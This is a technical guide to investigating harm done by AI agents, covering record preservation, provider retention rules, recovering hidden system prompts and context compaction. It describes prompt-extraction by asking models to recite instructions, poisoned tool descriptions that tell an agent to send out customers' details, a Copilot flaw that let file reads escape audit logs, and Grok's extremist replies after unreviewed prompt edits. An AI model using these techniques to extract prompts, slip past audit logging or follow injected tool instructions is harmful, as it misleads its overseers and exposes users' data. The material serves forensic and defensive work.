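| Format | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| WARC file | What the server sent in reply to a particular request, and when | How the page looked, which parts reached the model |
| Rendered page, as a screenshot or PDF | What a person would have seen after the scripts ran | Invisible text, parts outside the picture, which parts reached the model |
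| Plain text of the tool output | What the tool returned | What the tool removed, how the page looked, whether the text really came from that page |

WARC, short for Web ARChive, is an international standard that libraries use to preserve websites. A WARC file can hold each request and response in full, with the headers and the time. For a page that relies on scripts, the file needs to include everything the scripts loaded, since some of the page's content, such as an account number, might arrive in a separate response. Opening the file later runs the scripts again, and they may behave differently, for example if they check the date.

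The recording has to come from the agent's own traffic. If separate software visits the page a second later, its WARC file records a different response, and so does a public web archive's copy. A company can record this traffic with a proxy, a server that relays the agent's web requests and saves the replies.

For most agents that read text, the best combination is a WARC file, which records what the server sent, and the plain text of the tool output, which records what the model received. A screenshot adds little unless the agent worked from images or the investigation depends on what a human visitor would have noticed. If the agent worked from screenshots, those screenshots show what it saw, and the plain text may include words that never appeared in them.

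None of these formats proves by itself that the website sent the content. The encryption that protects web traffic lets each end of a connection detect changes made to the data on the way, but it leaves no signature that an outsider can check later. A company could write a false WARC file with an ordinary text editor. Hashes and outside timestamps can't rule out that a record was false from the start, so the evidence is stronger if an independent party operates the proxy.

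## Securing the surviving records, including those other companies hold

Some of the records that could explain harm done by an agent last only hours, because the software deletes them on a schedule. Restarting the agent, updating it or asking it what happened can destroy others. Whoever discovers the harm should therefore copy the records before looking for explanations.

### The first hours

A workable order is:

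1. Stop the agent from doing more harm without closing the program, for example by revoking its access to the bank account.
2. Stop automatic deletion, but first copy any logs that a change of settings might erase.
3. Copy the remaining records before anyone restarts or updates anything.
4. Ask outside companies to preserve what they hold.
5. Hash every copy as soon as it exists, and note who made it and who has handled it since.

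Closing the program erases whatever the harness held in memory, possibly including the assembled context, and reopening it may start a cleanup. According to dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing*, which cites The Register, Claude Code deletes expired transcripts every time it starts. In the OpenClaw version that Gruber and Hilgert tested, log cleanup ran at startup and whenever someone changed the logging settings. An administrator who restarted that agent two days after an incident, or made its logging more detailed to learn more, could have erased the log of the incident.

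If the agent runs on a virtual machine, a snapshot that includes memory can save the disk and the running program together. Otherwise, investigators have to choose between first copying the memory, which takes skill and time, and first saving the logs that are about to expire. Most will do better starting with the logs, since few tools can interpret an agent's memory.

An agent with scheduled tasks may keep working and editing its own notes while people decide what to do. Blocking its network access usually stops the agent because the harness can no longer reach the model.

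Asking the agent why it acted adds the question and answer to the history that investigators want to preserve. In a long session, the exchange may also fill the context and trigger compaction. OpenClaw can run a silent turn shortly before compaction that reminds the model to write lasting notes to disk, so a question could change the memory files. The agent may also use tools to answer. Investigators who want to question the agent should use a copy that has no access to live accounts, and should treat its answers with caution.

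Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing each item on collection, storing it where nobody can change it, and logging every transfer, as is usual in digital forensics. If the agent is still writing to a file, the hash identifies only the copy, so the investigator should note exactly when the copy was made. The note should also give the file's original location, the machine, its time zone and the command used, because another investigator may have to explain the copy a year later.

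### What to copy from an OpenClaw machine

Gruber and Hilgert's catalogue of OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 is a useful worked example. That version kept nearly all its data in `.openclaw`, a hidden folder in the user's home directory.

| Record | Location in the tested version | What to know before copying |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | `agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl` | Deleting a session only renamed its file, adding `.deleted` and the time, and removed it from the index |
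| Configuration and backups | `openclaw.json`, `openclaw.json.bak*` | Each backup recorded when the settings last changed |
| Instructions and memory | `workspace/*.md`, `workspace/memory/` | Both the agent and the user could edit these at any time |
| System-prompt report | `agents/{id}/sessions/sessions.json` | It could disappear or show only the latest state |
| Register of subagents | `subagents/runs.json` | An entry could expire 60 minutes after its creation, though the subagent's transcript often remained |
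| Runtime logs | `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | OpenClaw deleted files older than 24 hours |

OpenClaw deletes its dated log files after 24 hours and stores them outside the main folder, so someone who copies only `.openclaw` misses them. The logs can contain evidence that the transcripts lack. For example, Gruber and Hilgert found entries listing the tools the model could use on a run, although they could link an entry to a session only by its time. Current OpenClaw logs also record when Anthropic reports clearing old tool results on its server, with the number of results and tokens.

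Configuration backups help establish which settings applied at the time of the harm. If one backup records a change on March 10 and the next a change on April 2, the first is the best guide to the settings during an incident on March 20. Comparing the two shows what changed afterwards. OpenClaw may not have saved every version, so the settings on March 20 may have differed from those in the backup.

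Deleted transcripts are easy to overlook. In the tested version, deleting a session removed it from the index but left a renamed file that an investigator could still open. Investigators should therefore copy the whole sessions folder, including files the index doesn't list.

Gruber and Hilgert built the catalogue from their before-and-after disk images, which also revealed deleted files, renamed files and changed timestamps. They filtered out the operating system's background activity. Because they knew what had happened between two images, they could link each remaining change to an action.

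Investigators can use the same method on an agent that nobody has catalogued. They install the same version on a spare machine, save an image, repeat the action in question and save another image. This works well for finding where an agent stores things but less well for reproducing what it wrote. File locations and formats stayed the same across the study's runs, while the model's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied even with identical requests. Gruber and Hilgert didn't test how long the traces last.

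A catalogue of where agents store records goes out of date quickly. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, current versions keep sessions and transcripts in one database per agent, `openclaw-agent.sqlite`, and the old transcript folder holds only archives and leftovers from earlier versions. New entries go first into a companion file whose name ends in `-wal`. Investigators need to copy both files together, since the main one alone may lack the last few messages, which are often the important ones. In remote mode, according to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, the database is on the remote host, so a search of the user's laptop would miss it.

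OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* gives the current deletion rules. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw now puts the transcript in a compressed archive. The archive has no expiry date by default, but OpenClaw may remove it to make room if an agent's data exceed 10 GB. Setting the maintenance mode to "warn" pauses cleanup by age, number of sessions and disk use. Sessions from isolated scheduled runs expire after 24 hours under a separate setting, which also needs changing.

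Before saving a transcript, OpenClaw also masks the passwords, card numbers and other secrets it recognizes. The tool the agent calls still receives the real value, so a masked number in the transcript doesn't mean the agent sent a masked number to the bank.

### Deadlines for other coding agents

Thirty days is a common default for records on a user's own machine.

| Record | Location | Default deletion |
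|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts | `~/.claude/projects/` | After 30 days |
| Claude Desktop and Cowork transcripts that Claude Code keeps | The user's machine | No age limit in current versions |
| Gemini CLI sessions | `~/.gemini/tmp/<project_hash>/chats/` | After 30 days, along with tool outputs and activity logs |
| Codex chats saved to a ChatGPT account | OpenAI's servers | None until the user deletes them, then within 30 days |

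Keeping transcripts for a month leaves little time to catch financial errors. A company that checks its bank statements at the end of each month might not discover a wrong payment made on the 2nd until the 31st, with one day left to save the transcript.

Claude Code's transcripts are especially worth saving because, according to Anthropic, they can contain the system prompt, tool definitions, request parameters and instruction files along with the conversation. To delay their deletion, an administrator can raise the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting before anyone starts the program again. Setting it to zero produces an error and doesn't turn deletion off. Claude Code may also keep drafts and helper scripts in a temporary folder, which the operating system can clear when the computer restarts.

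According to Google's *Session management*, the session records of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, include tool inputs and outputs, token counts and any available summaries of the model's reasoning. When Gemini CLI deletes a session, it also deletes the session's tool outputs and activity logs, so investigators can't count on recovering these after the session is gone.

Codex keeps one local file per session in dated folders under `~/.codex/sessions`. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) lists prompts, responses, tool calls, approval decisions and token counts among the contents. The approval decisions could show whether a person agreed to a harmful action. For chats saved to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* warns that nobody can recover a deleted chat, not even customer support, so the company should immediately tell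 the user not to delete any chats.

### What model providers keep

A provider may still have inputs that the company never saved, along with any text the provider added. How long it keeps them depends on the product and on whether the customer has a zero data retention agreement.

| Record | Default retention | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days | None, apart from legal and misuse exceptions |
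| The same for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors | 30 days | Agreement normally unavailable |
| Transcripts of agents hosted by Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them | Agreement doesn't apply |
| OpenAI abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | No customer content, with rare exceptions |
| Responses stored through OpenAI's Responses API | At least 30 days | None |
| Conversations stored through OpenAI's Conversations API | Until the customer deletes them | Agreement doesn't apply |
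| Google Cloud's Deep Research sessions | Seven days | Still kept for seven days |

The first row is uncertain. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a 30-day limit for deleting API inputs and outputs, but *API and data retention* indicates that by default Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content, except for its most capable models. A company should ask Anthropic for a copy at once, without assuming that one exists.

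Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention since June 9, 2026, on every platform that offers those models, even for customers who have zero data retention for other models. When a company uses the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud provider, so a request for it would have to go to that provider.

Some evidence remains even under a zero data retention agreement. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automated checks for misuse, and may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. These records could show that a classifier flagged a request, though it probably wouldn't flag an ordinary mistake such as a wrong payment. The agreement also doesn't cover some features. For example, Anthropic can keep data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days.

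Useful records may also survive at Google Cloud when a company thinks it has zero data retention. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers have to take additional steps to achieve zero retention for Google's own models, and the company may have skipped one.

Large organizations should check for copies of transcripts that are no longer on employees' machines. Anthropic's Compliance API can give an organization access to transcripts of local Claude Code and Cowork sessions, which Anthropic stores for six years by default. It doesn't capture sessions under zero data retention.

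OpenAI says its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, but it doesn't promise that they hold every complete input. Stored responses are likely to be more useful, if the harness left storage on. With zero data retention, OpenAI treats storage as off even when the request turns it on. A response generated in the background may still remain for about ten minutes, but that is too short for anyone to notice harm and retrieve it.

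These policies set out how long providers keep data but do not guarantee customers a copy. The company should therefore first ask the provider to preserve the data, then negotiate access. In its request, it should specify the account, the period with its time zone, and the request identifiers. It should ask for the exact model version and the final input, including anything the provider added or removed.

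Preserving the model version is urgent because the provider may soon replace it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a hypothetical example in which an AI agent working as a financial adviser steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The regulator can preserve only transcripts and the version names it was given, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped record linking an action to the model version, configuration and retrieved documents behind it. There is not yet a standard for such a record or a standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider.

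### Tool vendors and audit logs

Companies that run outside tools keep their own records and set their own deadlines for deleting them. OpenAI notes that data sent to a third-party tool server is subject to the third party's retention policy, and Anthropic notes that website publishers may keep the addresses an agent requested. In the invented payment case, the company should write to the model provider, the supplier and the bank on the same day. The supplier's web server may have logged the agent's visit at 14:05, and its publishing system may still have the page as it stood then.

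A vendor's audit log can also be incomplete. Zack Korman, a security researcher at Pistachio, reported in August 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarize a file without the audit log recording that it had read the file, if the user simply asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it that month, but issued no public vulnerability number and told Korman that it didn't plan to notify customers.

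A missing audit log entry from before the fix is therefore weak evidence that Copilot didn't read a file. Microsoft didn't plan to tell customers about the gap, so many investigators may rely on those logs without knowing about it. Records from another part of the system, such as Copilot's answers, could reveal a file access that the audit log missed, which is a good reason to collect overlapping records even when one log seems sufficient.

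### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring. Dehghantanha and Homayoun single out several of its articles as preconditions for investigating AI. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system.

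The six-month minimum is much longer than the 30-day defaults of many coding agents, so a company with a high-risk system would have to change those settings. But Article 12 refers to events and doesn't expressly require companies to log the complete input to each model call, so a company could probably comply with it and still be unable to reconstruct an agent's context.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so it can't make a quick repair that overwrites the evidence. Deployers must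 inform the provider and the authorities under Article 26, and Article 73 applies to them directly if they can't reach the provider.

Most companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk even then. Ezell and colleagues note that the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

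Data-protection law puts pressure on companies to delete records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The retention rules in Articles 19 and 26 also allow for data-protection law. However, the right to erasure does not apply to data a company needs for legal claims, which will often include the records of a harmful incident.

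A narrow hold is usually the best way to reconcile these duties. The company suspends deletion for the affected agent, accounts and dates, records why, restricts access and sets a date to review the decision. Deletion continues for everyone else, because keeping every customer's conversations after one payment went wrong would be hard to justify. A very narrow hold can miss relevant records, such as an earlier session in which the agent saved a misleading note to its memory, so it should include any session that wrote to the files the agent later read.

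### What developers should retain and report

Ezell and colleagues recommend separating what goes into every incident report from what developers and deployers keep for investigators who ask. This lets companies share the basic facts widely without publishing customers' emails.

| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and component, with times and identifiers |
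| System | Exact model and system versions, links to public documentation, settings such as temperature and random seed | Training and design documents, change logs for the model and harness |
| Tools | Name, version, abilities, access requirements, user data collected | Actions attempted, data returned, errors, how the agent gained access, the tool's state |

The tool's state is easy to forget. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording it, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses the tool. In the payment case, the equivalent is the list of approved accounts as it stood at call 34. If an employee added the new account the next day, investigators who saw only the current list would wrongly conclude that the agent had no need to ask.

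Public documentation changes too, so Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived versions from the time of the incident. They also note that users may have information the developer lacks, such as which permissions they gave the agent or what software was on their machines. Developers could ask users for it, but they may miss the report's deadline if they wait for every reply.

For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues want developers to have secure ways to let investigators work with the same model version in the same environment. This would help outsiders who have the logs but can't run the model. But it would be expensive, and developers have reason to resist close scrutiny of their mistakes, so voluntary programs may not be enough.

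They also recommend keeping logs for longer where harm is more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported an incident. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions and agents that can make purchases through customers' accounts. This seems more practical than keeping every agent's logs for the same long period, since most of an organization's AI use carries little risk. Logs from an accounts agent that can send 18,400 euros without a person's approval should clearly be kept for longer.

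## Recovering hidden system and operator prompts

Many transcripts omit the agent's standing instructions, which may explain a harmful action better than the conversation does. Several parties write these instructions, so an investigator first has to work out whom to ask for them.

### Who writes the standing text

| Author | Typical text | Who can read it | Who keeps old versions |
|---|---|---|---|
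| Model developer | Date, default settings, rules of conduct | Often only the developer | The developer |
| Operator | Company rules, such as when to ask before paying | The operator and the model provider, rarely the user | The operator, if it uses version control |
| Harness maker | How to edit files, run commands and finish a task | Anyone who can capture the request | The harness maker, or the public if the code is open |
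| Tool and plug-in makers | Tool descriptions, skill files | Anyone who can capture the request, though few people look | The tool maker, sometimes nobody |
| Harness or provider, during a session | Automatic reminders about goals, budgets or rules | Anyone with the complete input for that call | Whoever wrote the reminder |

Text added by the model's developer is the hardest to get. For example, OpenAI's server adds a message to Codex requests, and xAI adds text in front of requests to its Grok models. Operators have better access to their own prompts but may not have kept them. The old wording is lost if an employee edits the prompt in a web form that saves only the latest version.

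Automatic reminders are easy to miss because they arrive in the middle of a session and many interfaces don't display them. In April 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who collects system prompts, described a new Codex command that lets the user set a goal and keeps the agent working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Codex does this mainly by adding stored prompts at the end of a turn. If an agent kept working without asking anyone, investigators should look for such prompts just before the harmful action as well as at the top of the context.

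### Where to look, from strongest to weakest

1. The logged request
2. The prompt template in version control, with the values filled in at the time
3. Configuration backups, chosen by date
4. Logged tool definitions
5. Prompts that the developer has published
6. Text that the model recites when someone asks for its instructions

A logged request shows the system and operator prompts, except for anything the provider added. Without one, the next best source is the template, but it lacks the values filled in when the prompt was built. Suppose the operator prompt in the invented payment case came from a template that let the agent pay without asking below a certain limit. The template wouldn't show whether the agent could pay 18,400 euros without asking, because the limit that day might have been 5,000 euros or 20,000. Investigators would also need the setting that supplied the limit.

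Investigators also need the deployment log, because version control records when somebody changed a file, not when the change reached the running agent. The recorded dates can also be made up. Willison had Claude Code turn Anthropic's published prompts into a version history with invented dates, to make the changes easier to browse. He explained this openly and it was harmless, but a company could do the same to hide a late edit.

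If the harness is open source, as Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe are, investigators can download the version that was running and read its prompts. xAI opened the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in 2026, but Willison noted that it was released as a single commit with no earlier history. If the harness is closed, investigators can install the same version and capture what it sends, as Willison did with Claude Code. The capture will contain the date and settings from when it was made, and possibly newer wording if the harness has updated itself.

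Backups and logs can fill some of the gaps. Besides the dated configuration backups, Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's session index could hold the exact text about skills that the model had received. This text is a small part of the system prompt, but investigators don't have to reconstruct it. The tool definitions in OpenClaw's logs also let investigators compare runs and discover tools that someone has since removed, which could include a payment tool the agent had on the day of the harm.

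### What published prompts leave out

Only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and xAI, had published the prompts of their main products by early June. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and three Chinese companies had published none for their deployed models, although some have open-source coding agents with readable prompts. The index also found that xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025.

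Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs its changes to them. They don't apply to the API, so they reveal little about an agent that another company built on Claude. Investigators also have to choose a version by date, because the prompt for a single model can change. The index lists three updates to the Sonnet 4.5 prompt.

The published text also leaves out most of the material about tools. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked or reconstructed. For the five Claude models with both an official and a leaked prompt, the official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the difference was instructions for tools. These instructions may matter most to someone investigating an agent, since they can include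 rules about when to use a tool and when to ask first.

Leaked prompts could fill this gap, but they need care. Patsakis and colleagues measured the share of the official prompt's five-word sequences that also appeared in the leaked file. It was between 76% and 94% for four models and only 38% for Sonnet 4.6. A high share suggests that the leak includes the real published text, but it doesn't authenticate the other 17,000 words. Their leaked file for Claude Fable 5 had about 17,500 words, while AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us* (2026) put the same model's prompt at around 25,000. The two may come from different dates or from sessions with different tools switched on, and an investigator couldn't easily tell which was closer to the agent's input.

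Leaks are even worse as a record of changes. In one series of leaked Claude prompts, consecutive versions differed by about 15,000 words on average, counting additions and removals, compared with about 1,300 in the official Sonnet series. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the gap to instability in the leaks and warn against treating them as a history of the production prompts. But part of the gap could reflect real changes, because the official series omits the tool instructions, which may change more often than the rest.

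Details in an undated copy of a prompt can show the earliest date it could have been written. The Claude Opus 5 prompt mentions that Anthropic restored access to two models on July 1, 2026, so that version can't be older than that, though it could still have been in use months later.

### Testing a prompt that a model recites

When nothing else survives, investigators can ask the model for its instructions. The answer is a lead to check against other sources. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most such answers are paraphrases, and they acknowledge that agreement between attempts doesn't measure accuracy.

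A few checks help to sort good recitals from bad ones:

1. Ask in several fresh sessions with the same model version, tools and settings. Within one session, the model can simply copy its earlier answer.
2. Compare the answers word by word. Passages that change each time are probably paraphrased or invented.
3. Match the text against fragments known from another source. If the company wrote the operator prompt, it can see how accurately the model repeats that part.
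4. Look for facts that the model could have learned only from its input, such as today's date.

Willison used the last two checks on GPT-5 in August 2025. A request to OpenAI's API that contained only the words "current date" returned the correct date, so something had supplied it. The model still returned the date when Willison added a system prompt, so the hidden text was present with or without one from the customer. Another user, Tommy Hughes, had got the model to recite what looked like this text, including a default level of 3 for "oververbosity", or length of answer. Willison found the same unusual term in an earlier leak from ChatGPT, and GPT-5 gave its setting as about 3 when asked. Willison thought the recital was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it. The date test is the strongest evidence, but it confirms only one line of the text.

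Consistent answers can badly mislead someone trying to recover a system prompt. In late 2025, Richard Weiss asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message and got a section that described Claude's character and values. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss regenerated the answer ten times and found only one small difference, a missing parenthesis. The document ran to about 14,000 tokens. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that it was based on a real document that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The document had never been part of the system prompt. Anthropic published a full version in January 2026, which Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, measured at more than ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 prompt.

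An investigator who relied on the ten matching answers would have wrongly concluded that the agent's context included 14,000 tokens that were never there, although a token count might have exposed the error. Weiss found that some sections matched another user's copy word for word despite different starting contexts, but still could not rule out a "consistent hallucination". Matching answers show that the model reliably produces a text, but not whether the text came from the context, from training or from a tool.

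Web search creates the same uncertainty. In July 2025, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's chatbot, got it to display part of a system prompt. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt online. Investigators should therefore turn search off for these tests if they can, though this may also change the prompt.

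Recovered text that matches a known fragment of one product's prompt may still come from a different product. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in one Tencent coding prompt also appeared in the prompt for Cline, an open-source coding agent. The opening sentences of the two prompts were identical except for the agent's name.

### Tool descriptions, models and settings that change

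A user who approves an outside tool usually approves it once, but the tool's server can send a new description whenever the harness connects. A dishonest tool maker could show a harmless description, then later add an instruction telling the agent to send it customers' details. Ezell and colleagues cite research on tools that look innocent but carry malicious instructions in their descriptions. These instructions can affect the agent even if it never uses the tool, because the description is normally in the context on every call.

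The surest way to find a change in a tool's description is to compare the version logged at approval with the one logged on the harmful call. Some records, such as OpenClaw's prompt report, keep only the length of a tool's definition. Comparing lengths can show that the definition changed but not how, and it can miss a change that leaves the length the same. The description the server sends today is also weak evidence, because a dishonest tool maker would probably restore the harmless text after an attack. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the usage instructions an agent received for each tool and to record whether it received them in a prompt or through training.

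The model can change during a session too. According to Gruber and Hilgert, OpenClaw adds an entry to the transcript when this happens, and its records include the setting for how much the model should reason. But a harness can't log a change that the provider doesn't report to it. The hidden GPT-5 text that Hughes recovered included a "Juice" value of 64, which many users believe controls the amount of reasoning. If a provider lowered such a number, the agent could become more careless even though the customer's request and the model name stayed the same. Only the provider's records would show the change, so investigators should ask the provider for the settings as well as the hidden text.

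### The Grok incidents of 2025

Two incidents at xAI are unusual because the company publicly blamed standing instructions and described what had changed. Both involved the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI announced that someone had altered the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin (2025) reported that the person, whom xAI didn't name, had bypassed the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and set up a team to monitor Grok around the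 clock.

xAI could evidently trace the edit to a particular time, but its statement described the instruction without quoting it. Grok gave users its own account of the wording, which was only a recital. Soon afterwards Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. With the altered prompt, outsiders could have looked for a connection themselves.

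In the more serious July incident, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without being prompted to. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code that feeds into the bot restored a set of old instructions at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behavior changed, and identified three main passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others encouraged it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. The company concluded that these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

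Ablation is much better evidence than reading a prompt and picking out the line that looks worst. Before xAI's explanation appeared, for example, Willison suspected a line in the published prompt about not avoiding politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed different text, and the sentence about not being afraid to offend did not appear in its published prompt history. xAI updated that collection by hand, and the old instructions had come in through other code, so the prompt outsiders could read was real but lacked the lines at fault.

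Outsiders also couldn't repeat the ablations, because xAI's statement included no test results and they had neither the complete prompt nor the same setup. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on xAI's word and may cover only part of the cause. Maginative (2025) reported that Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, and that he blamed "garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt change could make other companies' models misbehave as badly. The prompt and the underlying model could both be responsible. Removing a line can show that this model misbehaved only when the line was present, but not that the line would have the same effect on a safer model.

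Publishing the prompts did make later fixes visible. In mid-July, xAI announced changes to Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions. Willison (2025) could read the new lines on GitHub, including one telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, and see that xAI later extended that line. Public prompts can also reveal problems a developer is trying to suppress. In April 2026, Willison found an instruction in Codex's code for GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, raccoons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

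### Secrecy, disclosure and the middle courses

One main reason companies keep prompts secret is security, since an attacker who knows the exact rules can look for ways around them. When Anthropic began publishing Claude's prompts, ITPro reported industry warnings about this risk but suggested that the decision hadn't greatly increased it. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Patsakis and colleagues found some defense against manipulation in the prompts of 35 of the 62 companies, but most of these relied only on an instruction not to reveal the prompt. The researchers had those prompts mainly because someone had extracted them anyway. This doesn't prove that secrecy always fails, because a collection of leaks can't include the prompts that stayed secret.

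Companies also keep prompts secret because they have commercial value. Patsakis and colleagues assigned roughly 58% of the words in their collection to tools and procedures and 5% to safety policy, using a classifier that was right on 35 of 48 test passages. Much of what companies protect is therefore engineering work that competitors could copy. This is a fair objection to publishing every prompt in full, but a weaker one to showing an investigator, in confidence, the prompt that was in use at a particular time.

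The case for disclosure is that without it, nobody outside the company can check its explanation. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers may not use the best methods for finding causes and have little incentive to share unflattering results. After the July incident, even a well-informed outsider examined the wrong lines of the prompt. However, an investigator with confidential access to the full prompt could have repeated xAI's ablations without publishing anything.

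Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree, under Measure 7.1, to include the system prompt in a confidential report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI as signatories to that chapter, while Meta declined to sign. The measure gives regulators a baseline, but it covers the developer's prompt, not the operator's, and the prompt may have changed between the report and an incident.

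To document changes to its prompts, a company could publish a hash of each new prompt and the time it was deployed, while keeping the text private. After an incident, it would give the text to investigators, who could check it against the hash. The company should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, so that outsiders can't test guesses about a single changed line. It should separately log values that change on every call, for example in its call records.

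It also matters which text is hashed. The hash of the template that xAI published in 2025 probably wouldn't have changed during the July incident, because the harmful lines weren't in the template. A hash of the complete standing text, computed just before each call, would have changed at about 11 PM on July 7.

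## Working out what remained after compaction or truncation

Late in a run, the harness, a gateway or the provider may have shortened the history the model receives, usually without changing the saved transcript. Investigators therefore can't assume the model still had an instruction just because it appears in the complete transcript.

### How a context shrinks

| Change | What the model has afterwards | Trace it usually leaves |
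|---|---|---|
| A summary replaces the history | A few thousand tokens in place of perhaps 100,000 | A summary entry and a sharp drop in input tokens |
| Placeholders replace old tool outputs | A note that there was an output, often with the request that produced it | Totals in the provider's response or a marker in the transcript |
| Software removes old reasoning | The model's messages and actions without the reasons for them | A setting in the request, sometimes totals |
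| Software drops the oldest turns | Only the newer turns | Often just a drop in input tokens |
| A subagent returns only its conclusion | The conclusion, without the pages or files behind it | A separate record of the subagent's session |

When software compacts a session more than once, each new summary condenses the previous one, so details can disappear. In *Automatic context compaction*, Navid (2025) had a Claude agent work through five customer-support tickets and compacted the history whenever the input passed 5,000 tokens. The first compaction cut the input from 5,661 tokens to 2,087. Its summary included a tracking number that a customer had reported as invalid. The second summary mentioned the complaint but not the number. The loss did no harm because the agent had finished that ticket, but an investigator who read only the first summary would wrongly think the number was still in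 the model's context after the second compaction.

Removal of old reasoning is harder to notice, because all the messages and tool outputs remain. Claude Code had a bug of this kind from March 26 to April 10, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, every later request in that session made the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most command-line sessions. If a Claude Code session from that period has an idle gap of more than an hour, Claude may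 have lost earlier reasoning after the gap.

A subagent's context can shrink too. Docker's agent software, for example, compacts each agent's session by default once the session's estimated size passes 90% of the context window. A subagent may therefore have lost part of a document before writing the conclusion that the main agent relied on, so investigators need to reconstruct both contexts.

### Anthropic's readable summaries

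Anthropic offers two kinds of server-side compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the older kind, which starts when the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default. The model named in the request writes a summary, the server returns it in a readable `compaction` block, and the model continues its reply from the summary. On later calls, the server ignores all messages before the block, even if the harness still sends them.

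Even a complete log of the request can be misleading, because on the call that triggers compaction, the request contains the full history but the model writes its reply from the summary. In Anthropic's example, the summarizing step has 180,000 input tokens and the reply step has 23,000. The response lists the two steps separately under `usage.iterations`, and its main token count leaves out the summarizing step. If the request uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, compaction can happen several times before the reply is complete.

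Compaction can also fail. If the request includes tool definitions, the model sometimes calls a tool instead of writing the summary, and the block comes back empty. Investigators should then treat the earlier history as unknown until Anthropic confirms what the model received.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer kind of compaction. The harness requests a summary when it chooses and puts the returned block first in a later request, in place of the messages it covers. The harness can keep the last few turns word for word. It can also continue working while the server writes the summary, so the time of the summary doesn't show when the model began to depend on it. For example, if a harness requests a summary after call 50 and inserts it before call 53, the model still has the full history on calls 51 and 52.

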